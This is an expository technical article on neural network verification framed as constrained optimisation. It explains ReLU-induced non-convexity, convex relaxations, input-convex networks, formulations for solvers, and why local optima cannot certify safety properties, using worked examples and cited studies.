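# Neural network verification as constrained optimisation: where the non-convexity comes from and how primal and dual methods handle it

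## Verification written as a minimisation problem

Neural network verification is the problem of proving that a trained neural network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a specified set. Testing cannot normally prove this, because the set is usually infinite and a network that passes every test can still fail on an input that nobody tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even that many simulations cannot rule out a fault between the simulated points once a neural network, whose inputs vary continuously, makes the decisions.

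A proof has to cover the whole input set at once. Optimisation can do this by finding the minimum, over all allowed inputs, of the margin by which the network's output meets the requirement. If this minimum is above zero, no allowed input breaks the requirement. Researchers first managed this for networks of non-trivial size around 2017, and an annual competition has compared their tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, which had 3,618 problems on 553 networks.

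### Networks, input sets and properties

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers and applies an affine map to it, which means that it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. It then passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Write x₀ for the input, Wₖ and bₖ for the weights and biases of layer k, and σ for the activation function. Then for k = 1, …, n−1

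```
zₖ = Wₖ xₖ₋₁ + bₖ
xₖ = σ(zₖ)
```

and the last layer usually has no activation function, so that the output is y = Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ. Each component of zₖ belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's pre-activation. Most verification work concerns the activation function ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron with a positive pre-activation passes it on unchanged and is "on"; with a negative one it outputs zero and is "off". Training has already fixed the weights and biases by the time anyone verifies the network, so they are constants here.

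A verification problem adds an input set X and a property that the output must have for every input in X. The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier, which scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. For a photograph that the network classifies correctly, X contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most a small ε. The property is that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout X. X is a box with one dimension per pixel value, so it has 3,072 dimensions for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 150,528 for the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition, a network with 138 million parameters.

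ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied, is much smaller and has served as a test case ever since. It gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. It originally stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with an array of 45 small networks that took up less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues worked on an early prototype of this array. Each network takes as input the distance and direction to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU neurons, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score.

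Two of their ten properties illustrate what one may want to prove. Property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Property 3 requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast. Each set of conditions, together with the ordinary limits on each input, describes a five-dimensional box. Property 6 needs two boxes because it covers distant intruders to the left and right but not ahead. A verifier can treat each box as a separate problem.

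These networks are tiny by present standards, but Reluplex took 394,517 seconds in total, more than four and a half days, to prove property 1 on 41 of them. It timed out on the other four. The 2026 competition still included ACAS Xu, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

### From a property to a margin

To turn a property into a minimisation, one first has to express it as a single number. The *margin* is a scalar function of the network's output that is positive exactly when the property holds. For property 1 it is 1,500 minus the score for clear of conflict. (The borderline case, a score of exactly 1,500, gives a margin of zero. Whether zero counts as a pass is a matter of how one states the property; from here on the property requires a margin strictly above zero.)

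For image robustness, the verifier compares the correct class with one rival class at a time. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, which is a linear function of the output with coefficient +1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 for every other class. With ten classes, there are nine rivals and one minimisation for each. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) instead defines a single worst-case margin, the smallest of these differences. The two approaches are equivalent because robustness requires the correct class to beat every rival, and each of these requirements can be checked separately.

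Property 3 is an "or", so it cannot be split in the same way. Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score if weak left, weak right or either strong turn has a lower one, and which of them does may vary between inputs. The correct margin is therefore the largest of the four differences found by subtracting each other score from the score for clear of conflict. This margin is no longer linear in the output, but extra layers can compute it. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that any combination of linear inequalities with "and" and "or" can be written as a few extra layers at the end of the network. The construction uses the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, which lets ReLU neurons compute a maximum. The enlarged network has one output, whose sign shows whether the property holds.

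It is therefore enough to consider linear margins of the form cᵀy + d, where the vector c and the number d come from the property. The verification problem is then

```
minimise     cᵀy + d
subject to   x₀ in X
             zₖ = Wₖ xₖ₋₁ + bₖ      for k = 1, …, n−1
             xₖ = σ(zₖ)             for k = 1, …, n−1
             y  = Wₙ xₙ₋₁ + bₙ
```

The variables are the input, all pre-activations, all activations and the output. For an ACAS Xu network, that makes 5 + 300 + 300 + 5 = 610 variables before any extra layers. The *feasible set* is the set of all combinations of values that satisfy the constraints. The choice of x₀ determines all the other variables, so a feasible point is the record of one run of the network on one allowed input. The minimum p* is therefore the worst margin that any input in X produces. (A minimum exists as long as X is closed and bounded, because the network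 is a continuous function.) The property holds exactly when p* > 0, since the input that attains a zero or negative minimum violates it.

One could substitute the layers into one another and minimise the resulting function of x₀ alone, with the same minimum. The layer-by-layer form is more useful because each constraint involves a single layer, so a method can approximate one constraint, or move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, and leave the others unchanged. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth et al., 2018) uses the same constraints but maximises the violation of the property, whereas the version above minimises the margin. The two objectives differ only in sign, so a lower bound in one version becomes an upper bound in the other.

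### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the answers of a verifier

Any input in X gives an upper bound on p*. Run the network on that input and compute the margin; the minimum cannot be larger. If the margin is negative, the input is a counterexample and the matter is closed. Property 2 for ACAS Xu, for example, requires that clear of conflict never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found inputs that break it in 35 of the 36 networks on which they tried it. (The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.)

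A positive margin at one input, or at a million, does not prove that the margin is positive at every allowed input. There are better ways to look for bad inputs than random sampling, such as moving the input step by step in the direction that reduces the margin. Such searches are called adversarial attacks, and they lower the upper bound on the minimum margin. But an attack may find no counterexample either because none exists or because the attack was weak, and Dvijotham and colleagues cite work in which weak attacks led to wrong conclusions about robustness. Verification therefore requires a proof that no counterexample exists, as Bunel and colleagues point out.

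A proof requires a lower bound L on p*, meaning that the objective is at least L for every input in X. If L is positive, so is p*, and the property holds. The exact value of p* is not needed. If the true minimum is 3, a lower bound of 0.01 proves the property just as well as one of 2.9. If L is negative and no counterexample has been found, the minimum lies between a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, so the result is "unknown".

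A verifier is *sound* if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds and never returns "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveys only sound methods, many of which give up completeness for speed. The annual competition also treats wrong answers as worse than undecided ones. It awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

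In practice, even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when it runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues give figures for an image classifier trained to be easy to verify, which classified 83.54% of the test images correctly. With each pixel value allowed to change by up to 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN, winner of the 2026 competition, proved robustness for 66.04% of the 10,000 images and left 6.58% undecided after 1,000 seconds on each.

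Most verification algorithms treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the network that actually runs rounds at every step. This doesn't change the optimisation problem, but it means that a proof about the problem applies to the idealised network rather than the one that runs. An input whose margin is extremely close to zero can therefore be a counterexample on one computer and not on another. Rounding also affects the verifier. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

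### Convexity, linear programs and relaxations

Convexity largely determines whether anyone can find the minimum of such a problem, or even a good lower bound. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, call a set convex when it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A solid disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment between its tips passes outside it. A function is convex when the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. A convex optimisation problem minimises a convex function over a convex set.

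Convex problems are attractive because every local minimum is a global one. Suppose that a point x is the lowest in its neighbourhood but that some other feasible point y is lower still. The straight line from x to y stays inside the feasible set because the set is convex, and the function along it lies on or below a line that slopes down from x to y. So there are feasible points arbitrarily close to x where the function is lower than at x, which contradicts the assumption. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. Boyd and Vandenberghe answer "generally, no" to the question of whether one can solve an optimisation problem, and they name convex optimisation as the exception.

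The simplest important case is the *linear program*, in which the objective is linear and every constraint is a linear equation or inequality. In three dimensions, we can picture the feasible set as a cut gemstone with flat faces, turned so that the objective decreases downwards. The minimum is then at the lowest corner, or along a whole edge or face if one lies level at the bottom. Standard software can solve linear programs with large numbers of variables.

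The verification problem would be a linear program without the constraints xₖ = σ(zₖ), since the objective is linear, the box X is defined by linear inequalities, and the affine maps are linear equations. These constraints make the feasible set non-convex because the activation function σ is nonlinear, and with them, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Liu and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in 2019, also attribute the non-convexity to the network entering the optimisation as a constraint.

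Optimisation methods for verification can be divided into primal and dual methods. Primal methods keep the values inside the network as variables and encode the activation functions as linear constraints, sometimes using integer variables. Dual methods move the network's constraints into the objective, which makes the remaining constraints much simpler but the objective more complicated. They usually also involve a relaxation.

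A *relaxation* is an easier problem that minimises the same objective over a set containing the original feasible set. Its minimum can therefore never exceed p*, so it is a valid lower bound, and if it is positive it proves the property. Many verifiers get their lower bounds this way. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes the usual relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with linear constraints, and notes that the resulting bound can be too weak to decide whether the property holds.

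The relaxation can give a weak bound because its feasible set includes points that the original problem excludes. Its minimum may lie at a combination of values that no run of the network could produce, such as a ReLU neuron that outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation is 0. A negative minimum at such a point is not evidence against the property. Running the real network on the input part of that point still gives a valid upper bound on the true minimum, and occasionally a counterexample. The *relaxation gap* is the true minimum minus the relaxation's lower bound.

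### A small network with a known answer

On a network of realistic size nobody can see the gap directly, because the true minimum is unknown. A network small enough to work out by hand makes it visible. Let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x + 1/4.

If x is zero or positive, the first ReLU gives x and the second gives 0, so g(x) = x − 0 − x + 1/4 = 1/4. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives −x, so g(x) = 0 − (−x) − x + 1/4 = 1/4. The margin is 1/4 at every input, and the property g > 0 is true. In the form used above, with z₁ and z₂ for the two pre-activations and a₁ and a₂ for the two activations, the problem is

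```
minimise     a₁ − a₂ − x + 1/4
subject to   −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
             z₁ = x,    a₁ = max(0, z₁)
             z₂ = −x,   a₂ = max(0, z₂)
```

The term −x can come from a direct connection between the input and the output, which many real networks have. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, for an aircraft taxiing controller, adds such a connection so that the property can refer to the inputs. In a layered network, where the output depends on the input only through the neurons, the term can come from a third neuron, a₃ = ReLU(x + 1). On the interval from −1 to 1 the pre-activation x + 1 is never negative, so this neuron is always on and a₃ = x + 1. The margin becomes a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + 5/4, which is the same function.

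Katz and colleagues explain their algorithm using a closely related network. They describe it as returning its input unchanged, but their equations add the two ReLUs, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is |x|. On the interval from 0 to 1, where they use the network, |x| equals x. With a minus sign between the ReLUs, the result is x for every real x, and the term −x then cancels it exactly.

Since g is constant, every input gives the same upper bound of 1/4 on the minimum. If a method returns a lower bound below 1/4 on this network, the whole shortfall is due to the method.

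## Why the network makes the feasible set non-convex

The running example has the same margin at every input, yet the feasible set of its minimisation problem is not convex. To see why, let X be a convex set of inputs and f a function on X. The graph of f, which is the set of all pairs (x, f(x)) with x in X, is convex exactly when f is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

To prove this, take two inputs p and q in X. The points (p, f(p)) and (q, f(q)) lie on the graph, and the midpoint of the segment between them is

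```
( (p + q)/2 ,  (f(p) + f(q))/2 )
```

If the graph is convex, it contains this midpoint. But the graph has only one point above the input (p + q)/2, so f((p + q)/2) must equal (f(p) + f(q))/2. The same argument for the other points of the segment gives f(tp + (1 − t)q) = t f(p) + (1 − t) f(q) for all t between 0 and 1. A function with this property for every pair of inputs is affine. Conversely, if f is affine, the whole segment lies on the graph. One pair of inputs for which f((p + q)/2) differs from (f(p) + f(q))/2 is therefore enough to show that a graph is not convex.

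An equality constraint y = f(x) can be non-convex even when f is a convex function. For example, f(x) = |x| is convex, and the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are on its graph, but their midpoint (0, 1) is not, because |0| = 0. The midpoint does satisfy the inequality y ≥ |x|. For any convex f, the constraint y ≥ f(x) is convex, because the region on or above the graph of a convex function is a convex set.

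Textbook definitions reflect this. eCampusOntario's *Convex Optimization Problems* allows convex functions in inequality constraints but only affine functions in equality constraints. The modelling software CVX, which accepts only problems that it can recognise as convex, applies a similar rule: under CVX's *The DCP ruleset*, both sides of an equation must be affine, whereas the larger side of an inequality may be concave and the smaller side convex. (The rule is slightly stricter than the geometry requires. The equation x² = 0 is not affine, but its only solution is a single point, which is a convex set. For equations of the form y = f(x) there are no such exceptions.)

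*Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) traces the non-convexity of verification to one constraint, the equation between the network's output and f(x). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the values of all layers as variables and attributes the non-convexity to the activation functions. The two accounts can disagree, because a network whose output is affine in its input can still have a non-convex feasible set when the values of its hidden neurons are variables.

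### Hidden neurons as variables

The input determines all the other variables, so the feasible set of the layer-by-layer problem is also the graph of a map, which takes x to all the pre-activations, activations and outputs. For an ACAS Xu network, this graph is a five-dimensional surface in a 610-dimensional space. By the midpoint argument, it is convex only if each of the 605 non-input variables is an affine function of the input on X.

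A ReLU neuron adds no non-convexity if it is on for every input in X or off for every input in X. Verifiers establish this with *pre-activation bounds*, numbers l and u such that the neuron's pre-activation z provably satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in X. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its activation a equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and a = 0. In both cases the neuron is *stable*. If l < 0 < u, the bounds don't rule out either state and the neuron is *unstable*. When no neuron is unstable, the network is affine on X, the feasible set is convex, and for a box X the verification problem is a single linear program.

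The feasible set is non-convex if even one neuron switches on X, meaning that its pre-activation z takes both negative and positive values there. In the earliest layer with such a neuron, z is an affine function of the input, because no earlier neuron switches. If z = −r at an input p and z = s at an input q, with r and s positive, the neuron's activations there are 0 and s. The midpoint of these two feasible points therefore has input (p + q)/2 and activation s/2. At that input the network computes max(0, (s − r)/2), which is smaller than s/2 by min(r, s)/2, so the midpoint is infeasible.

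An unstable neuron may never switch, because its bounds may be loose. If a verifier has proved only that z lies between −0.1 and 2, while the true range is 0.3 to 1.5, the neuron is always on and contributes nothing to the non-convexity of the feasible set. But the verifier has not proved this, so it must treat the neuron as if it could be off.

The feasible set of a ReLU network is made of flat, convex pieces, one for each *activation pattern* (a record of which neurons are on). Once the pattern is fixed, the network is an affine function, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce the pattern. The pieces meet where some neuron has a pre-activation of zero, and the set is non-convex only because they meet at an angle.

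In the running example there are two pieces. Leaving out z₁ and z₂, which are just x and −x, the feasible points (x, a₁, a₂) form a path through three corners:

```
x = −1:   (−1, 0, 1)
x =  0:   ( 0, 0, 0)
x =  1:   ( 1, 1, 0)
```

The path follows a straight line from the first corner to the second, then turns and follows another to the third. The midpoint of its endpoints is (0, 1/2, 1/2). But both ReLUs output 0 at x = 0, so the network cannot produce this point and the set is not convex.

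The graph of the margin g alone is a horizontal line segment, which is convex, so the non-convexity here comes from including the hidden variables in the formulation. It creates no false minima, because each input corresponds to exactly one feasible point and a small change in one means a small change in the other. The problem in all the variables therefore has the same local minima as the problem in x alone. The non-convexity matters when a verifier replaces the feasible set with a larger, convex one, because that set has to include points such as (0, 1/2, 1/2). This point is harmless because its objective value is 1/2 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = 1/4, the true minimum. Other extra points can have much lower values, and which ones the minimisation finds depends on the direction of the objective.

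### When the bend does harm

The equation a = max(0, z) combines two inequalities. The first, a ≥ max(0, z), defines a convex set and is equivalent to the two linear constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The second, a ≤ max(0, z), defines a non-convex set, because a line segment joining two points on the graph on either side of the bend at z = 0 passes above the graph.

Suppose that a appears in the objective with a positive coefficient and nowhere else. Minimisation then lowers a until it meets one of the two lower constraints, so a = max(0, z) still holds and a verifier can drop the upper side without weakening the bound. If the coefficient is negative, minimisation raises a, which has no upper limit once the upper side is dropped.

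The running example has one neuron of each kind, since its objective is a₁ − a₂ − x + 1/4. Replacing a₁ = max(0, x) with a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ x leaves the minimum at 1/4. Relaxing a₂ in the same way makes the objective unbounded below. Adding the crude upper bound a₂ ≤ 1, which holds on X, gives a minimum of −3/4, reached for instance at x = 0 with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1. This is 1 below the true minimum, and the whole gap comes from relaxing a₂.

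Anderson and colleagues put a figure on this loss for networks with one layer of ReLUs. They use a tighter upper side, the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. Its height above the ReLU is greatest at z = 0, where it is −lu/(u − l). They maximise their objective, so a neuron adds to their error bound only if its output weight is positive. In a minimisation the signs are reversed, and the bound on the relaxation gap is

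```
relaxation gap  ≤  sum over neurons with cᵢ < 0 of   |cᵢ| · (−lᵢuᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ)
```

where cᵢ is the coefficient of neuron i in the objective. Their theorem assumes that the relaxed and the original problem share an optimal input, but one can prove the bound without this assumption. Take the input part of the relaxed solution and run the real network on it. The result is a feasible point, so its value is at least the true minimum. It differs from the relaxed value only in the activations. Wherever cᵢ is positive, the relaxed activation is at least as large as the real one, so the difference does not contribute to the gap. Wherever cᵢ is negative, the relaxed activation exceeds the real one by at most −lᵢuᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ). In the running example a₁ costs nothing and a₂, with l = −1 and u = 1, costs at most 1/2.

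Their experiment on a small classifier of iris flowers, with four inputs and three outputs, is consistent with this. For each of the three neurons separately, they split the input set in two along the neuron's switching point, which removes that neuron's relaxation error. Splitting on the neuron that their formula ranked last gave the same bound as not splitting. Splitting on the neuron it ranked first tightened the bound enough to prove robustness for all ten inputs they tried.

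In deeper networks, the direction in which the objective pushes a neuron depends on the later weights. Suppose we minimise b in a network with two neurons in sequence, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − a), where x is between −1 and 1/2. Minimising b pushes a up, because a enters b with weight −1. The true minimum is 1/2, at x = 1/2. If a verifier keeps only the lower sides of both ReLUs, a can rise to 1 whatever x is, and the minimum falls to 0. The verifier needs the upper side of a to avoid this error, but can drop the upper side of b without changing the minimum.

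Every negative weight on the path from a neuron to the objective reverses the direction in this way. A neuron usually feeds many others through weights of both signs, so the objective can push it down along one path and up along another. Which path dominates may change with the input, because inactive neurons block the paths through them. A verifier therefore needs both sides of nearly every unstable neuron in an ordinary trained network.

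### Input-convex networks

If no later weight is negative, the direction never reverses. Amos, Xu and Kolter designed networks with this property in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016). After the first layer, the weights connecting each layer to the next are non-negative, and every activation function is convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. The first layer's weights, all biases, and the weights of extra connections from the input directly to later layers may have any sign. The networks include these extra connections because non-negative weights make it hard to pass the input along unchanged.

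The output of such a network is a convex function of its input. Each first-layer pre-activation is affine, and hence convex. Applying a convex, non-decreasing function preserves convexity, and so does adding convex functions with non-negative weights, so every unit in the later layers, including the output, is also convex in the input. Amos and colleagues used this property to make predictions by minimising the network's output over some of its inputs. They showed that with ReLUs the minimisation is a linear program, but they considered the program impractical to solve at their scale and used gradient-based methods instead.

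The linear program keeps only the lower side of each ReLU. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) proves that this is enough when the objective is to minimise the output. For a fixed input, any values that satisfy the lower sides have first-layer activations at least as large as the real ones. Since the next weights are non-negative, the second-layer pre-activations and activations are also at least as large as the real ones, and the same holds for each later layer up to the output. No relaxed point can therefore have a lower output than the real network at the same input. This step fails if any of these weights is negative, because an activation that is too large then makes the next pre-activation too small.

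They illustrated the difference by training an ordinary network and an input-convex one to approximate x² between −2 and 2, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. They then fixed the input at each point of a fine grid and minimised the output over a linear relaxation of each network. The minimum was well below the real output for the ordinary network, but equalled it at every grid point for the input-convex one. Both networks approximated x² about equally well, so the difference comes from the signs of their weights.

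Maximising the output of an input-convex network instead pushes every activation up, and the lower sides put no limit on how far it can rise. A convex function on a box still attains its maximum at a corner, because every point of the box is a weighted average of the corners and the function's value there is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira use these averages of the corner values as an upper side. Together with the lower side, it gives the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the network's output. The construction requires one run of the network per corner, and a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so five inputs require 32 runs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of runs has 925 digits.

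Input-convexity therefore helps verification only when the margin itself is convex. If an input-convex score had to stay above a threshold, the margin would be the score minus the threshold, and a linear program would decide whether the property holds. If the score had to stay below a threshold, as in property 1 of ACAS Xu, the margin would be the threshold minus the score, and the verifier would have to maximise a convex function. In image robustness, the margin is the difference between two scores, which is generally neither convex nor concave even if both scores are convex.

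### Equivalent ways to write one ReLU

Papers on verification write the ReLU constraint in several ways, and it can look as if some of them avoid the non-convexity. The three common ones are

```
maximum:   a = max(0, z)
cases:     (z ≥ 0 and a = z)   or   (z ≤ 0 and a = 0)
product:   a ≥ 0,   a ≥ z,   a(a − z) = 0
```

All three describe the same bent line in the plane of z and a, so none of them can make it convex. But they put the non-convexity in different places, and different methods can start from them.

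When the ReLU is written as a maximum, the non-convexity comes from the equality in the constraint output = max(0, z). Because max(0, z) is convex, replacing "=" with "≥" would make the constraint convex.

When the constraint is written as cases, each case describes a straight piece, which is convex. A point may satisfy either case, so the feasible set is the union of the two pieces, and a union of two convex sets is usually not convex. Integer encodings use a variable that can only be 0 or 1 to select the case.

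The product version consists of two linear inequalities and one quadratic equation. The equation requires a = 0 or a = z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The inequalities alone define a convex set, the points with a ≥ max(0, z), so the non-convexity comes entirely from the equation. At the infeasible midpoint of the running example, each neuron has z = 0 and a = 1/2, which satisfies both inequalities but makes the product a(a − z) equal to 1/4 instead of 0.

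*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of the product constraint. It splits each pre-activation z into a positive part s⁺ = a and a negative part s⁻ = a − z, both at least zero, with s⁺s⁻ = 0. A pre-activation of −3 then has s⁺ = 0 and s⁻ = 3. Without the product constraint, s⁺ = 2 and s⁻ = 5 would also be allowed, because their difference is −3, and the neuron could output 2 when it should output 0. If the input set has flat faces, everything else in the formulation of the network is linear. Semidefinite relaxations start from this quadratic form.

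Smooth activation functions have no such tidy split. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are S-shaped curves that are convex for negative z and concave for positive z. They contain no straight piece, so a neuron that uses one of them bends the feasible set whenever its pre-activation varies at all. (A single pair of points can miss this. The midpoint between z = −2 and z = 2 lies exactly on the graph of tanh because the curve is symmetric. Between z = 0 and z = 2 the midpoint has height 0.48, whereas tanh(1) is 0.76.)

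If the pre-activation z can have either sign, neither a ≥ tanh(z) nor a ≤ tanh(z) is a convex constraint, so a relaxation can lose precision in both directions. If z is never negative, tanh is concave over the values z can take, and a relaxation need not lose precision when the objective pushes the activation up. With ReLU, this holds when the objective pushes the activation down. According to Salman and colleagues, the tightest convex region around tanh is bounded by two straight segments and parts of the curve. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, use straight lines to enclose sigmoid, tanh and newer functions such as GELU, which many language models use.

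### Removing the hidden variables

Substituting the layers into one another leaves x as the only variable, and the problem becomes minimising cᵀf(x) + d over X. The feasible set is then the box X, a simple convex set. The non-convexity moves into the objective, which is a deeply nested and generally non-convex function.

In the running example, the substituted objective is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x + 1/4, the sum of a convex term, a concave term and an affine one. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the objective equals the constant 1/4 and the problem is convex. A general procedure that treats each term separately would not detect this cancellation.

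Work on power grids shows how much the choice of form can matter in computation. Grid operators want the cheapest way of running their generators that keeps the grid stable if one of them fails. Simulating the seconds after a failure is slow, so researchers train a network to predict the outcome and embed it as a constraint. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2024), in *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems*, did this for a synthetic grid with 37 connection points. Their networks take 117 inputs and predict the lowest frequency at each connection point in the 30 seconds after the loss of one generator, which must stay at or above 59.4 Hz. They compared three forms:

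- The full-space form makes every pre-activation and activation a variable, with one constraint per layer and step, as in the verification problem.
- In the reduced-space form, only the output is a variable, and one long algebraic expression contains the whole network.
- The gray-box form has the same few variables but no algebraic expression. The solver sends an input to the machine-learning software PyTorch and receives the output and its derivatives.

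All their networks used tanh because IPOPT, the solver, requires smooth functions. The table gives the largest network each form handled with exact second derivatives.

| Form | Variables in the problem | Largest network solved | Solution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-space | 4,192 | 578,000 parameters | 699 s |
| Reduced-space | 1,155 | 25,000 parameters | 1,125 s |
| Gray-box | 1,192 | 592 million parameters | 748 s on CPU, 15 s with a GPU |

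The full-space form failed on the next larger network, which had 7 million parameters, apparently because it ran out of memory. At every step, IPOPT solves a system of linear equations that grows with the number of neurons, and this took almost all of the running time. The reduced-space form kept the system small, but its algebraic expression became so large that the computer ran out of memory or reached the time limit while building and differentiating it.

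A follow-up paper, *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2025), repeated the comparison on different hardware and with a different linear solver. With the gray-box form, which this paper calls "reduced-space", the largest network, again with 592 million parameters, took 144 seconds on a CPU and 3 seconds with a GPU. The full-space form took 8,858 seconds on a network with 4 million parameters and did not finish within five hours on one with 68 million. On the 4-million-parameter network, it needed 2,505 steps, compared with 53 for the gray-box form. Parker and colleagues note that the theory of these methods does not yet explain the difference well.

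The full-space form has since become faster to solve. *Exploiting block triangular submatrices in KKT systems* (Parker, Garcia and Bent, 2026) uses the fact that each layer depends only on the one before it to solve the linear equations layer by layer, much like evaluating the network. On the largest networks in its three test problems, with 9 to 18 million parameters, this method was 2.9 to 15 times as fast as established routines.

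### What a local optimum can and cannot establish

Networks with hundreds of millions of parameters are far larger than most of those for which anyone has proved properties. Despite these times, verification cannot simply use the same method, because the solvers in all three studies look for local optima. An interior-point method such as IPOPT starts from a guess and improves it step by step until no small change helps. On a convex problem the result would be the global minimum, but with a network in the constraints there is no such guarantee.

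Even with a single neuron, a descent method can miss a violation of the property. Let the margin be x + 2 − 4 ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. It equals 1 at x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 0, and falls to −1 at x = 1. The property is false because the margin is negative at x = 1. A descent method that starts at x = −1/2 moves left, stops at x = −1 and reports a minimum of 1, which is only a local minimum.

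One of the 2025 experiments by Parker and colleagues shows this on a real network. They searched for the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit, summed over all pixels, that makes a classifier assign at least 60% probability to a chosen wrong digit. For the classifier with 5 million parameters, the full-space form gave a change of 6.1 and the other form gave 5.9. The two forms have the same solutions, so 6.1 was not the smallest change. There is no evidence that 5.9 is the smallest either. On the grid problem, every run that finished reached the same cost, in both forms and for all network sizes. This agreement between local searches is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the solution is globally optimal.

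For designing a grid schedule, this is often acceptable. An operator can check that a proposed schedule satisfies the constraints, and a schedule that is cheaper than the current one is useful even if a still cheaper one exists. Local search is just as suitable for attacks, since one run of the network confirms that the 5.9 change fools the classifier. In both cases the result is a single point, which is useful whether or not a better one exists.

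A safety proof needs a lower bound on the minimum margin. A local minimum gives only an upper bound, however many starting points the search tries. Anderson and colleagues ran a local solver from many starting points to estimate the true optimum for their iris classifier, but their certificates came from linear relaxations.

Convergence theorems need careful reading for the same reason. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, embed networks in problems with integer decisions and alternate between an integer solver and gradient steps on the network. On one large test their method took 8.7 seconds, while an exact encoding took at least 900. Their theorem guarantees convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, which a local optimum may also satisfy. It also assumes that the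 network's contribution to the objective is convex and smooth. ReLU networks are not smooth and are ordinarily not convex, so the theorem does not cover the ones in their own tests.

A further drawback of the gray-box form for verification is that it provides only function values and derivatives at the points visited so far, which guarantee nothing about the points in between. To obtain a lower bound, a method has to enclose the constraints in a convex set, which requires knowing what the constraints are. Parker and colleagues (2024) state that the gray-box form is unsuitable for global optimisation for this reason. The full-space form is slower for local search and has a bend at every neuron that switches, but it gives a verifier the exact location of each bend and how far it can extend.

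## How hard exact verification is

A non-convex problem can still be easy. The descent method in the last section failed on the margin x + 2 − 4 ReLU(x), but this function consists of two straight pieces that meet at x = 0. Its minimum over [−1, 1] must therefore lie at −1, 0 or 1, and three evaluations are enough to find it. Minimising a quadratic form xᵀAx over the unit sphere is also non-convex, but standard linear algebra solves it in any number of dimensions by finding an eigenvalue. The non-convexity of a ReLU network therefore does not by itself show that verification is hard. That requires a separate proof, which usually shows that a fast verifier could also be used to quickly solve another problem already believed to be hard.

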